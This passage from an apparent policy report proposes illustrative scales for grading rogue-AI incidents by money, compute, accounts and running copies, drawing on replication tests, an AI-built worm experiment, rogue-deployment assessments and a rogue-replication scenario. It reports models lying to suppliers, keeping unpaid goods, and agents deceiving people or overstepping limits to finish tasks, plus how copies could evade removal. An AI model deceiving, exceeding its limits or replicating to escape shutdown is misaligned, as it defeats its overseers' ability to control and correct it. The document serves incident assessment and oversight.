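The agent with the stranger's wallet has a reserve of $30,000, enough to rent one accelerator for 625 days at $48 a day. Anyone who can freeze the wallet can cut off that money. Until then, this agent can spend much faster than the one with customers. It could use the whole reserve tomorrow to rent 625 accelerators for a day.

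The agent that ran up the $30,000 cloud bill may hold no resources. The operator's loss is real harm, but if the loop only repeated work the operator had asked for, this is a budget overrun and probably not a control incident. Spending affects a resource grade when it bought something the agent still directs, and the grader then counts what was bought.

A spending threshold works best as an alarm, and it should be set relative to normal use. The small Mexican software firm whose Gemini key was stolen normally spent about $6 a day, and the thief ran up $82,314 in 48 hours. At an even pace, an alarm set at ten times the usual daily amount would have gone off after about two minutes, while one set at $10,000 would have taken nearly six hours. At a big AI lab, though, $10,000 of model use might be normal by early morning.

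### What an agent needs to keep running

Break-even, where a copy's income matches its running cost, is a natural place for the grade to change, because an agent that can cover that cost no longer depends on its operator. Using break-even also avoids having to defend a round number, and the threshold keeps its meaning when prices change. If compute gets cheaper, more agents will be able to support themselves, and their grades should rise.

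"Running cost" can mean very different sums. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, publishes what each model costs over a simulated year of running a vending machine. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the bill for calls to the model at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Renting one accelerator for a year at $2 an hour costs $17,520, or 168 times the GPT-6 Sol bill.

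Part of that gap comes from the workload. Running a vending machine takes only a few thousand messages a year, while a rented accelerator is available around the clock. The rest comes from what the money buys. An agent that buys calls from a model provider runs cheaply, but the provider can close its account. A copy running from stolen weights has no provider to cut it off, but it needs its own hardware, and a large model may need several accelerators. A grader using break-even first has to establish which kind of agent is involved.

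Break-even also ignores how much money an agent has. An agent that makes a dollar a day above its costs passes even if it never owns more than $500, while an agent that has stolen $5 million and earns nothing fails. The second agent could run ten copies at $48 a day each for 28 years. Runway is a better measure for this agent, but it would drop to about ten days if the agent started 10,000 copies. A threshold for balances therefore needs some measure of how much the agent could do at once.

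### What agents earn when somebody tests them

Whether break-even is a useful threshold also depends on how many agents can reach it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, once proposed a demanding test of an agent's ability to make money, in which it must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) lists what success would involve. The agent would have to control a bank account, enter contracts, research the market and set up a shop, and it might hire people or make copies of itself for specialised tasks. It would therefore acquire most of the resources in a resource grade in the course of making the money.

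Hadfield reports that in 2023 Suleyman thought such an agent could be two years away. Forecasters on Metaculus were more doubtful. In November 2025, the community estimate for *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024), a question with 58 participants, was a 17.8 per cent chance of success before 2030. The displayed range was 8 to 61 per cent, so forecasters disagreed widely. The estimate is also a year old, and models have improved a lot since.

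The Suleyman test is too high a threshold for grading incidents. It requires a tenfold return, but an agent with $100,000 could run one accelerator for more than five years without earning anything. It would be alarming if an agent passed the test without being instructed to, but a grader would learn very little from a failure.

A real agent has had the same starting sum, though to run a physical shop. On 1 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna, which is built on Anthropic's Claude. According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, Luna had a $100,000 budget, a credit card and the goal of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone, hired two people and found painters on Yelp. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise. A scheduling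 failure closed the shop for three days. The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders called this unlikely.

The founders were right. After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade site's summary of other press reports. Revenue was around $20,000, roughly enough to cover the cost of the AI that managed the shop but none of the other expenses.

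Luna estimated that it would break even at about $500 a day, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Its revenue was $20,000 over five months, or about $130 a day. Even the $500 estimate looks low. The same article gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $250 a day, and the AI costs about another $130 a day, which leaves about $120 of the $500 for two employees' wages and stock. Investigators who find an agent's business plan on a seized server should probably recalculate its figures.

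Luna also had plenty of human help. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. According to etailment, Andon Labs also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. An agent hiding from its operator would have nobody to do any of this, so Luna's results, if anything, overstate how well such an agent would do running a shop. They are less informative about an agent that sells only online, pays no rent and needs no staff on site.

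The earlier office-shop experiments also improved over time. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For phase two, Anthropic brought in newer models, better tools and an AI "CEO", and the business grew to three cities. By December, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, according to *Project Vend* (2025).

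People were involved throughout. The AI shopkeeper couldn't pay for stock on its own, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. People delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and one employee stopped the agents from signing an onion futures contract that a 1958 law forbids. Anthropic describes the amount of human support as "a great deal". Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, who were unusually patient with an AI shopkeeper and unusually interested in buying tungsten.

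In one message, the CEO agent reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80. The error of about $64 is small, but it is another reason for graders to rely on payment records.

Simulations give much better results. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) mainly tests whether models stay coherent over long periods, but it also measures their ability to acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance,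 averaged over several runs.

Nobody helps the model during the run, but it starts with a business, a bank account, a storage address and a machine already in place, and it never has to hide what it is doing.

In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had $16,484.21 and GPT-6 Astra had $15,514.70, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 (cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*), and Gemini had about a quarter of that.

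Whether the best models break even depends on which running cost the grader uses. Gemini made about $44 a day, not counting the initial $500. That would cover many times over the few hundred dollars a year that such a model might cost through a provider, but not quite the $48 a day for one accelerator. On Andon Labs' trend line, the best score rises by $822 a month, which would close that gap in about two months.

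The simulated figures may be too high or too low, because a model that guesses it is being tested may not behave as it would with real money. Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth with $9,628.48 after recognising the test and recalling the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and paid 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

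Competition reduces earnings, even with only two rivals. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 ran machines at the same location, their balances were 27, 25 and 12 per cent lower, respectively, than when each ran alone.

Dishonesty may raise earnings. Andon Labs found that all three of those models lied to suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told reporters that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests. A rogue agent has presumably already stopped following some of its operator's rules, so an estimate based on Luna, which let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, could be too low.

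An AI system could make far more money from theft than from trade. In a study from December 2025, Anthropic simulated attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Three models together produced simulated thefts worth about $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers had already robbed. Against newer contracts with no known flaw, the total was only about $3,700, and one of the models ran up about $3,500 in fees to find it, so it roughly broke even. The smaller total is the better guide to what those models could have found for themselves at the time, because the larger one depends on flaws that attackers had already exposed.

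The tests suggest that an agent with a large balance is unlikely to have earned it honestly. The best simulated year of legal trading brings in about $16,000, and the best-documented real shop is losing money. A grader who finds an agent with $500,000 should therefore check for theft or fraud before looking for legitimate sales.

### What a sum buys

Purchasing power measures the size of a sum, which break-even does not. The table shows how much accelerator time three round sums would rent. The $2 price is an illustration, not a market quote, and the columns beside it show the results at half and double that price.

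| Sum | At $4 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 accelerator for 104 days | 1 accelerator for 208 days | 1 accelerator for 417 days |
| $1 million | 29 accelerators for a year | 57 accelerators for a year | 114 accelerators for a year |
| $100 million | about 2,850 for a year | about 5,700 for a year | about 11,400 for a year |

This is useful because it puts money and stolen compute on the same scale. An agent with $1 million and an agent that has hijacked 57 accelerators for a year could do comparable amounts of computing, so a grader would want to treat them alike. The table also shows how much the three sums differ in what they allow. An agent can keep a copy or two running for months with $10,000, and a small team of copies with $1 million. With $100 million it could, in principle, run something the size of a company.

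An agent can probably rent one accelerator with a prepaid card and a plausible name, but anyone who wants thousands will have to talk to a salesperson, sign a contract and pass identity checks. The $100 million row is therefore an upper limit on how much computing the agent could get quickly. Money can also buy things that accelerator time doesn't measure, such as human labour, stolen passwords or the goodwill of somebody who works at a data centre. A few thousand dollars paid to the right employee might help an agent more than a year of computing.

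The bigger problem with a fixed dollar figure is that the amount of compute it buys changes over time. Suppose a threshold is set at $1 million because that sum rents 57 accelerators for a year. If the rental price halved every two years, the same sum would rent 228 after four years, and the threshold would have to fall to $250,000 to mark the same amount of compute. If nobody revised it, the scale would become more lenient, because agents with four times the computing power would get the same grade as before.

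Model prices can change much faster than that. GPT-6 Sol gets 93 per cent of Astra's Vending-Bench score for about an eighth of the cost. A threshold based on the price of running Astra for a year would be nearly eight times too high for an agent that could switch to Sol.

Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s, and ordinary prices have risen several times over since then, so the rule now covers transactions worth much less in real terms. If an AI threshold were fixed at $10,000, that sum would buy less of a bribed employee's time each year but more compute.

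One fix is to write the thresholds in accelerator-hours and publish the dollar equivalents once a year. At $2 an hour, $10,000 becomes 5,000 accelerator-hours, $1 million becomes 500,000 and $100 million becomes 50 million. Some drift would remain, because next year's accelerator will do more in an hour than this year's. Naming a reference chip would help, but it would make the scale a bit more tedious to use.

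A break-even threshold, which a system crosses when its income covers its running costs, doesn't go out of date as a fixed figure does. But establishing both amounts may take weeks and still leave a wide margin of error, while a grader can read a balance off a public ledger in a minute. In the first hours of an incident, a fixed figure is therefore more useful, even if it is somewhat out of date.

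### Damage figures in laws and severity scales

Some laws and severity scales for AI already include dollar figures for damage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses finer bands. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a five-point severity scale using the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings, see each other's reasons and then revise. A financial loss of $1 million to $100 million counted as "substantial", $100 million to $10 billion as "severe", and $100 billion or more as "catastrophic". Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no label in the published text.

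Such figures are less solid than they look as a basis for thresholds on holdings, although a grader who uses them won't be accused of having made them up. The SB 53 figure comes from a legislature, and the Delphi researchers drew their bands from existing harm frameworks. But the two sources imply very different ratios of money to human harm. The severe band on the Delphi scale tops out at $10 billion or a million deaths, which works out at $10,000 per death. The two criteria in SB 53 are $1 billion and 50 people, or $20 million per person. The legislators and researchers picked round numbers that seemed about right for each kind of harm and didn't mean them as exchange rates. Saeri and colleagues themselves warn that the anchors at each level might not be equivalent.

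Thresholds this high would also defeat the purpose of grading by resources, because an agent could acquire a lot of computing power before its grade changed. At $2 an hour per accelerator, an agent with just under the SB 53 threshold could rent about 57,000 accelerators for a year, and one just under the severe band could rent about 5,700.

The relation between money held and damage done depends on how the agent got the money and what it does with it. If an agent steals $100 million and leaves it untouched, its holdings and its victims' loss are both $100 million, at least until somebody recovers the funds, so a threshold set for damage also works for holdings. If it earns the $100 million from satisfied customers and leaves it in a wallet, it has done no financial damage. If it spends a few thousand dollars on a successful attack on a hospital network or a stock exchange, the damage could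 be thousands of times the most it ever held. The PocketOS agent wiped out a company's database without spending anything.

An AI agent can cause large damage without large holdings, because a single mistaken command to a payment system or a power grid requires only one login with too many permissions. Some people expect the two to go together. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is a small play-money prediction market on whether such an incident will directly cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026. Its price in May implied a 25 per cent chance, though with so few participants that is weak evidence. One commenter found it hard to imagine damage on that scale unless the system had enough autonomy to establish itself permanently on some unsecured servers, which might be true of a long campaign.

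Damage figures can help set the top level of a money scale. Stolen money is a loss to its owner, so an agent that takes $100 million from other people has already caused a severe incident on the Delphi scale, whatever it does next. The top level could therefore sensibly start at $100 million, if only because nobody could call that an overreaction. Damage figures don't help with the lower levels, where most incidents will be.

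### The sums that banks already report

The limits that financial institutions already use are at the other end of the range. Besides following the $10,000 rule for cash, US banks have to report transactions that look suspicious, which can involve smaller sums. The advantage of adopting such a limit is that banks already have monitoring software, trained staff and a place to send reports. An agent that moves money through a bank could show up in that system before its operator notices anything.

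The limits are still a poor measure of how serious an incident is. Governments introduced them to trace crime and tax evasion, and many ordinary transactions exceed them. The cash rule doesn't apply to an agent that never uses cash. If an agent keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet and only it has the keys, there may be no institution able to report anything until the agent tries to convert the money into dollars. Reports of suspicious payments go to the government's financial investigators, who have no particular reason to suspect an AI system or to contact the company that runs it.

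A bank's report is therefore more useful as evidence than as a grade. It can show that an account exists and when money moved through it. A payment over $10,000 doesn't by itself make an incident worse than one with a $9,000 payment.

### An illustrative scale for money

The table below combines the two better approaches by grading balances on purchasing power and income on break-even. It is an illustration made for this report, and no law or standard uses it. It has five resource levels, from 0 to 4, and an incident gets the higher of its balance and income levels. Balance and income include only money outside sanctioned use.

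| Resource level | Peak balance at $2 an accelerator-hour | Same limit in accelerator-hours | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing | none |
| 1 | up to $10,000 | up to 5,000 | below running costs |
| 2 | $10,000 to $1 million | 5,000 to 500,000 | covers running costs |
| 3 | $1 million to $100 million | 500,000 to 50 million | covers running costs and exceeds $1 million a year |
| 4 | over $100 million | over 50 million | covers running costs and exceeds $100 million a year |

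Spending has no column, because it serves only as an alarm.

The income column matters most for an agent that reinvests its earnings, such as the hypothetical agent whose copies each earn $60 a day. With ten copies, it earns $219,000 a year and is at level 2 because it covers its costs. With 10,000 copies, it earns $219 million a year and is at level 4. Graded only on its balance, it would stay at level 1 throughout.

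Levels 2 and 3 each cover a hundredfold range of balances, so an agent with $1.1 million gets the same level as one with $90 million. The bands are this wide because the evidence is usually poor. A grader who misjudges a wallet's value or the price of compute by a factor of two will normally still choose the right level. Narrower bands would distinguish more cases, but the grade would often change when somebody found another wallet address or the price of a cryptocurrency moved.

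Income is a less reliable measure, because the step from level 1 to level 2 depends on comparing income with running costs, and both are uncertain. An agent that earns $44 a day might be at either level, depending on whether it pays $48 a day for its own accelerator or a few dollars for somebody else's model. If the records don't show which, the cautious choice is level 2 until someone has identified the machines it runs on. Unspent money also counts in full. An agent that has left $2 million untouched for six months may have no plans for it, or may not have found anyone willing to rent it a server, and its wallet balance would be the same either way.

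## Where to set thresholds for compute, accounts and running copies

An agent that has taken over an office laptop can send email and search the web, but it probably can't run a copy of itself there, because the model won't fit in the laptop's memory. It might be able to run one on a single data-centre accelerator. The minimum hardware needed to run one copy of a capable model is a natural threshold for the compute grade, much as break-even is for income. Below that threshold, the agent depends on someone else to host its model, and the host can cut it off.

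### The hardware needed to run one copy

A model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the accelerators that run it. The memory they need equals the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the bytes each one takes up, commonly two. Some people save memory by rounding the weights to as little as half a byte each, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, is a good example because anyone can download its weights and researchers have tested whether it can copy itself. Its 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits within the 80 gigabytes of memory on the larger version of the A100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2020. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, running on a single A100, succeeded in 33 per cent of its attempts to break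 into vulnerable machines and install working copies there. The lower bound is therefore about one accelerator, which costs $48 a day at an illustrative price of $2 an hour.

Bigger models need more. The table counts 80-gigabyte accelerators for the weights alone, and its last row is hypothetical.

| Model | Memory at two bytes | Memory at half a byte | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 either way |
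| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 244 GB | 61 GB | 4, or 1 at half a byte |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 25, or 7 at half a byte |

Small open-weight models have lowered the bound quickly. In the same tests, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in only 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two of the most capable models of 2025, had success rates of 6 per cent and zero. A model that fits on one accelerator can now do what the best models could barely do in 2025, and in another year a gaming PC may be enough. Writing the threshold as "enough hardware to run one copy of a capable model" rather than "one A100" would avoid the need for regular revision.

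The number of copies a given machine can run is harder to estimate. Several agents can share one set of weights, but each also needs memory for the text it is working on. An 80-gigabyte accelerator running Qwen3.6-27B at two bytes per parameter has 26 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for five agents if each needs 5 gigabytes. On the same assumption, a server with eight such accelerators could run 40 agents if each accelerator held its own set of weights, or 117 if all eight shared one set. The agents would slow each other down, and real servers need some memory for other things. Even so, an investigator who finds one eight-accelerator server can't assume that it ran only one copy, or only one per accelerator.

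Hardware beyond what the first copy needs also matters. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, describes a feedback loop in which more compute makes an agent more capable, which lets it get more compute. This is a good reason to set several compute thresholds instead of one. The loop is weaker for a small model, though. A thousand copies of a model that is mediocre at hacking can attack a thousand targets at once, but they may all fail against the same well-defended target. A count of copies should therefore always include the name of the model.

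### How developers have described replication

AI developers have tried to define such thresholds before, when deciding which models need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included an "Autonomy level 1" for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind reasoned that a lack of resources wouldn't limit such a model, so its activity could grow a lot. The concern was misuse, where a person sets the model loose on purpose.

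The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer has a level for replication. The closest is a level for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when it understands its own deployment, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Other levels cover speeding up or automating AI research. A model could reach any of these levels without being able to rent a server.

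OpenAI made replication less prominent too. Its April 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a "Research Category", a label for capabilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI committed to developing threat models and tests for these capabilities. Its tracked categories have thresholds and required safeguards. In December 2025 they were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the twelve company policies METR compared, only that of Magic, which develops coding models, named autonomous replication among the threats it covered.

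In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's change. On his reading, OpenAI doesn't consider replication worrying enough unless someone can name a specific harm it would cause, and he thinks that defending only against moves people can specify in advance is "doomed". OpenAI's position is easier to defend for a model that has only passed a test than for an agent that is already renting a server. A grader who finds such an agent can't wait for someone to work out what it was planning.

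All these levels describe what a model could do. To use the 2024 wording as an incident threshold, a grader needs a record for each part of it:

- **Acquiring resources**: a payment, or the log of a break-in.
- **Running a copy**: a process on the new machine, or requests from it to a model.
- **Sustaining the copy**: something the agent did later to keep it going, such as paying the second month's rent or restarting it after a crash.

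The requirement that a copy be sustained is the easiest to overlook. An agent that starts a copy on a server with an hour of free credit has run a copy but hasn't sustained it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a full working replica (the model's weights, application code and software environment) on other machines without human supervision. The definition of a running copy used here is broader, because it also includes an agent program that sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere. This makes it better for finding everything that needs switching off, though the stricter definition is right for judging whether an agent has become independent of its host.

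### What the tests have shown

RepliBench is the most systematic attempt to test the separate steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built it from 20 tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to install themselves on the compute and keep access to it.

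AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the wild or would try to do so spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* noted that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts at the time.

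Those results are more than a year old, and newer tests have gone further in installing copies. Air and colleagues had models install Qwen's weights on vulnerable machines. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. The copies were of Qwen, not Opus, which nobody outside Anthropic can download. They would still count as running copies if an agent started them without instruction, because the agent would be directing them. A copy of Qwen could also repeat the process against a new target.

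*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of replication across a whole network. The researchers built a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, that uses an open-weight model to plan its attacks. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm on average gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and installed copies of itself on 20.4. One run reached a seventh generation of copies.

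The model needs only one GPU. When the worm took over a machine that had one, it ran the model there, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine. Twenty infected machines may therefore include only a few that can run the model. An investigator who counted machines would then get a much larger number than one who counted GPUs, although both counts would be correct.

People built and launched this worm, so it is evidence about capability and not a control incident. The researchers deliberately gave it no way to hide its activity. Its 20 copies show that an AI system can spread through a network of weak machines, but they give little indication of how long the copies would last once a security team started looking for them.

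### Minimal and robust rogue deployments

METR's assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deals more directly with survival. It distinguishes a minimal rogue deployment, which only has to exist, from a robust one, which has to withstand people trying to find it or shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents of February and March 2026 couldn't hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or make one that would survive a high-priority effort to remove it.

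The agents' uneven skills explain this result. They could complete software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills a deployment needs once somebody is trying to find it. METR's researcher inside Anthropic got past the monitoring software, but METR thinks monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, and monitors can usually read an AI model's reasoning on hard tasks.

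METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This suggests that agents trying to finish a task will acquire most unsanctioned compute, and they may not defend it afterwards.

METR acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn from the pilot without anyone outside knowing, and a conclusion from March may be too reassuring by now. But the distinction doesn't go out of date, and it is useful for grading. An agent with 500 copies on one cloud account loses them all when the provider closes the account, while an agent with five copies at five providers, under five names, may have five copies running again a week after investigators find four of them.

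Suppose investigators need a separate action to remove each group of copies, and each action succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of removing everything is that probability multiplied by itself once for each action:

| Separate removals needed | All succeed if each has a 90% chance | All succeed if each has a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
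| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 1,000 | effectively never | under 0.01% |

The number that matters for persistence is how many separate actions it takes to stop all the copies. This can be far lower than the number of copies, because closing an account or unplugging a server stops every copy running on it. Even a fairly sloppy team will probably manage a single action, but if a thousand are needed, a very good team will almost certainly miss something, and a surviving copy may be able to start new ones.

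In reality the removals aren't independent. If all the copies got in through the same flaw, investigators who know the flaw can find the rest quickly, but a team that misses one copy may miss every one if they all use the same disguise. The calculation also assumes that investigators know how many copies there are, which they often won't.

Incident records provide evidence of persistence only if somebody has tested it. The weakest evidence is surviving routine clean-up, such as a process that periodically shuts down idle services. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test of this kind, in which agents face repeated threats of termination. Surviving an active search is stronger evidence, and surviving a high-priority shutdown is stronger still. The Sepolia wallet incident went unnoticed for three months, but this is not evidence of robustness because nobody was looking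 for it.

### Could there be 100,000 rogue copies?

So far these numbers are small. Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a fictional variation on the widely read AI scenario *AI 2027*, gives an idea of what the top of a scale might look like. In it, somebody releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and people set copies loose, often with some cryptocurrency to start with. By November 2026 about 100,000 rogue copies are running. In early 2027 a stronger model called Agent-2 leaks and replaces most of them, and the population reaches about a million, then 1.7 million by the middle of the year.

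November 2026 has arrived, and no one has reported anything close to 100,000 rogue copies. The scenario is still useful for checking whether such numbers are physically possible.

If each of the 100,000 copies ran a model like Qwen3.6-27B on its own accelerator, they would need 100,000 accelerators, which is fewer than a single one of the largest AI data centres has. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $4.8 million a day. If five copies shared each accelerator, they would need 20,000, and each copy's share of the rent would be $9.60 a day. The best simulated vending business made about $44 a day. The first figure in the scenario is therefore hard to rule out on hardware grounds, although 100,000 copies would be competing for the same customers and would have to get past any checks cloud providers make.

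It is much harder to find enough hardware for a million copies of a frontier model. Suppose each copy of Agent-2 needs a server with eight accelerators. Without sharing, a million copies need 8 million accelerators, enough to fill 80 data centres with 100,000 each, and the rent is $384 million a day. The copies would have to outbid the companies already using that hardware, which would push up the price. If ten copies share each server, they need 800,000 accelerators and $38.4 million a day, or $38.40 per copy. A million copies are therefore plausible only if they share hardware heavily, which also makes them easier to remove, because investigators stop ten copies with each server they switch off.

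Ånestrand seems to have hit the same limit. A reply under the LessWrong copy of *AI 2027* variation, apparently his, gives a maximum of a few million copies based on Agent-2 because the model is so large. He also doesn't treat the number of copies as a measure of danger. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, he describes the rogue AIs of mid-2026 as "too dumb to be a major concern", and the story changes course only when a single much smarter system escapes.

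Many of Ånestrand's 100,000 rogue agents wouldn't count as resources held in a control incident. About 70 per cent exist to earn money, and most of those pay it to the people who launched them. Ånestrand calls them rogue because nobody can control them any longer, but instructed acquisitions don't count under the grading rule. A grader would therefore leave out the agents still doing what their owners asked, or list them separately, as with other agents released to fund themselves.

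### Ranking accounts by what they allow

Counting accounts tells a grader almost nothing, so the threshold has to depend on what the most powerful account can do. A simple order has four ranks:

1. An identity that can post, such as a social-media profile or an email address.
2. An identity that can pay, such as a bank account or a key that bills somebody for AI use.
3. An identity that can create other accounts.
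4. An identity that can administer infrastructure, meaning that it can start, change or delete the machines and data that other people rely on.

The order reflects how much further an agent can get from each account. A company's cloud administrator can usually create accounts that can run up bills. An agent with an email address can get a payment account only if it can pass the checks required to open one. Such checks still seemed to be an obstacle in February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* named identity verification for cloud computing as a step that models couldn't reliably complete. Ånestrand imagines later models getting around these checks by hacking, or by paying and deceiving people who can pass them.

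The order also matches how hard each kind of access is to revoke. Closing a posting account is enough to remove the system's access to it, but a system with administrator access may have created other accounts and changed the logs that would show them.

The order's biggest weakness is that it ignores scale. Administrator access to one internet-connected camera ranks above control of a bank account with $10 million in it. A posting account ranks lowest even if it belongs to a head of state and a false message from it could crash a stock market. The order also omits read-only access, which could be enough to copy a hospital's patient records or an AI company's model weights.

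It can also get the order wrong. A verified bank account in a real person's name may be harder for an agent to replace than control of a badly secured server, and losing it may set the agent back more. A grader can fix some of this by noting whether the account affects one device, one organisation, or many organisations that depend on the same service. Accounts that can spend money are better graded on the money scale, by how much the agent could spend before somebody revokes them.

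### An illustrative scale for compute, accounts and copies

The table extends the money scale to compute, accounts and running copies, with the same levels from 0 to 4. Its thresholds are illustrations made for this report. None comes from a developer's framework or from METR, AISI or any other body.

| Resource level | Compute: peak accelerators held for at least a day | Accounts: most powerful one held | Running copies: separate removals needed |
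|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | too little to run one capable copy | can post, or spend up to $10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | enough for one copy, up to 50 | can spend up to $1 million, or create other accounts | 2 to 10 |
| 3 | 50 to 5,000 | can spend up to $100 million, or administer one organisation's infrastructure | 11 to 1,000 |
| 4 | over 5,000 | can spend more than that, or administer infrastructure many organisations depend on | over 1,000 |

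The compute column's limits of 50 and 5,000 accelerators come from the money scale. They are roughly the numbers that can be rented for a year with $1 million and $100 million, rounded down. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is instead based on the hardware needed to run one copy. The money scale would put that boundary at 5,000 accelerator-hours, or a bit over half a year on one accelerator, so the two methods roughly agree at present. They will give different boundaries if capable models keep shrinking.

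Agents that hold hardware only briefly need a different measure, because 64 accelerators held for ten minutes can't do much. If an agent holds hardware for less than a day, the grader can multiply accelerators by hours and use the limits on the money scale. The 64 accelerators would then count as about 11 accelerator-hours, which is level 1. The one-day cut-off is arbitrary, and an agent with 10,000 accelerators for 12 hours would get only level 2, which may be too lenient if it used them to crack passwords.

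The copies column measures how hard the copies are to remove. It leaves out how much work they can do because the compute column covers that. The boundaries at 10 and 1,000 come from the removal table. A team with a 99 per cent chance of removing each copy will probably remove all of 10 copies, but almost certainly not all of 1,000. If investigators know that a copy is running but can't find it, level 2 is a sensible minimum until they do.

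An incident's grade is the highest of its four levels, because adding the resources together would count some of them twice. The grade goes up by one level, to a maximum of 4, if copies or access survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. An agent with three copies at three hosting companies would be at level 2 when investigators first found it, and at level 3 if one copy was still running after they thought they had shut down all three.

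Accounts will often determine the grade, because one stolen administrator login is enough for level 3, while reaching that level through compute takes at least 50 accelerators. Level 3 may be right for a bank but is surely too harsh for a three-person company with one server. A grader can reduce this problem by reporting which resource produced the level, for example "level 3, on accounts". This shows readers that the agent had administrator access to one company's systems, not control of a large number of machines.

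## Five incidents of 2025 and 2026 graded by resources

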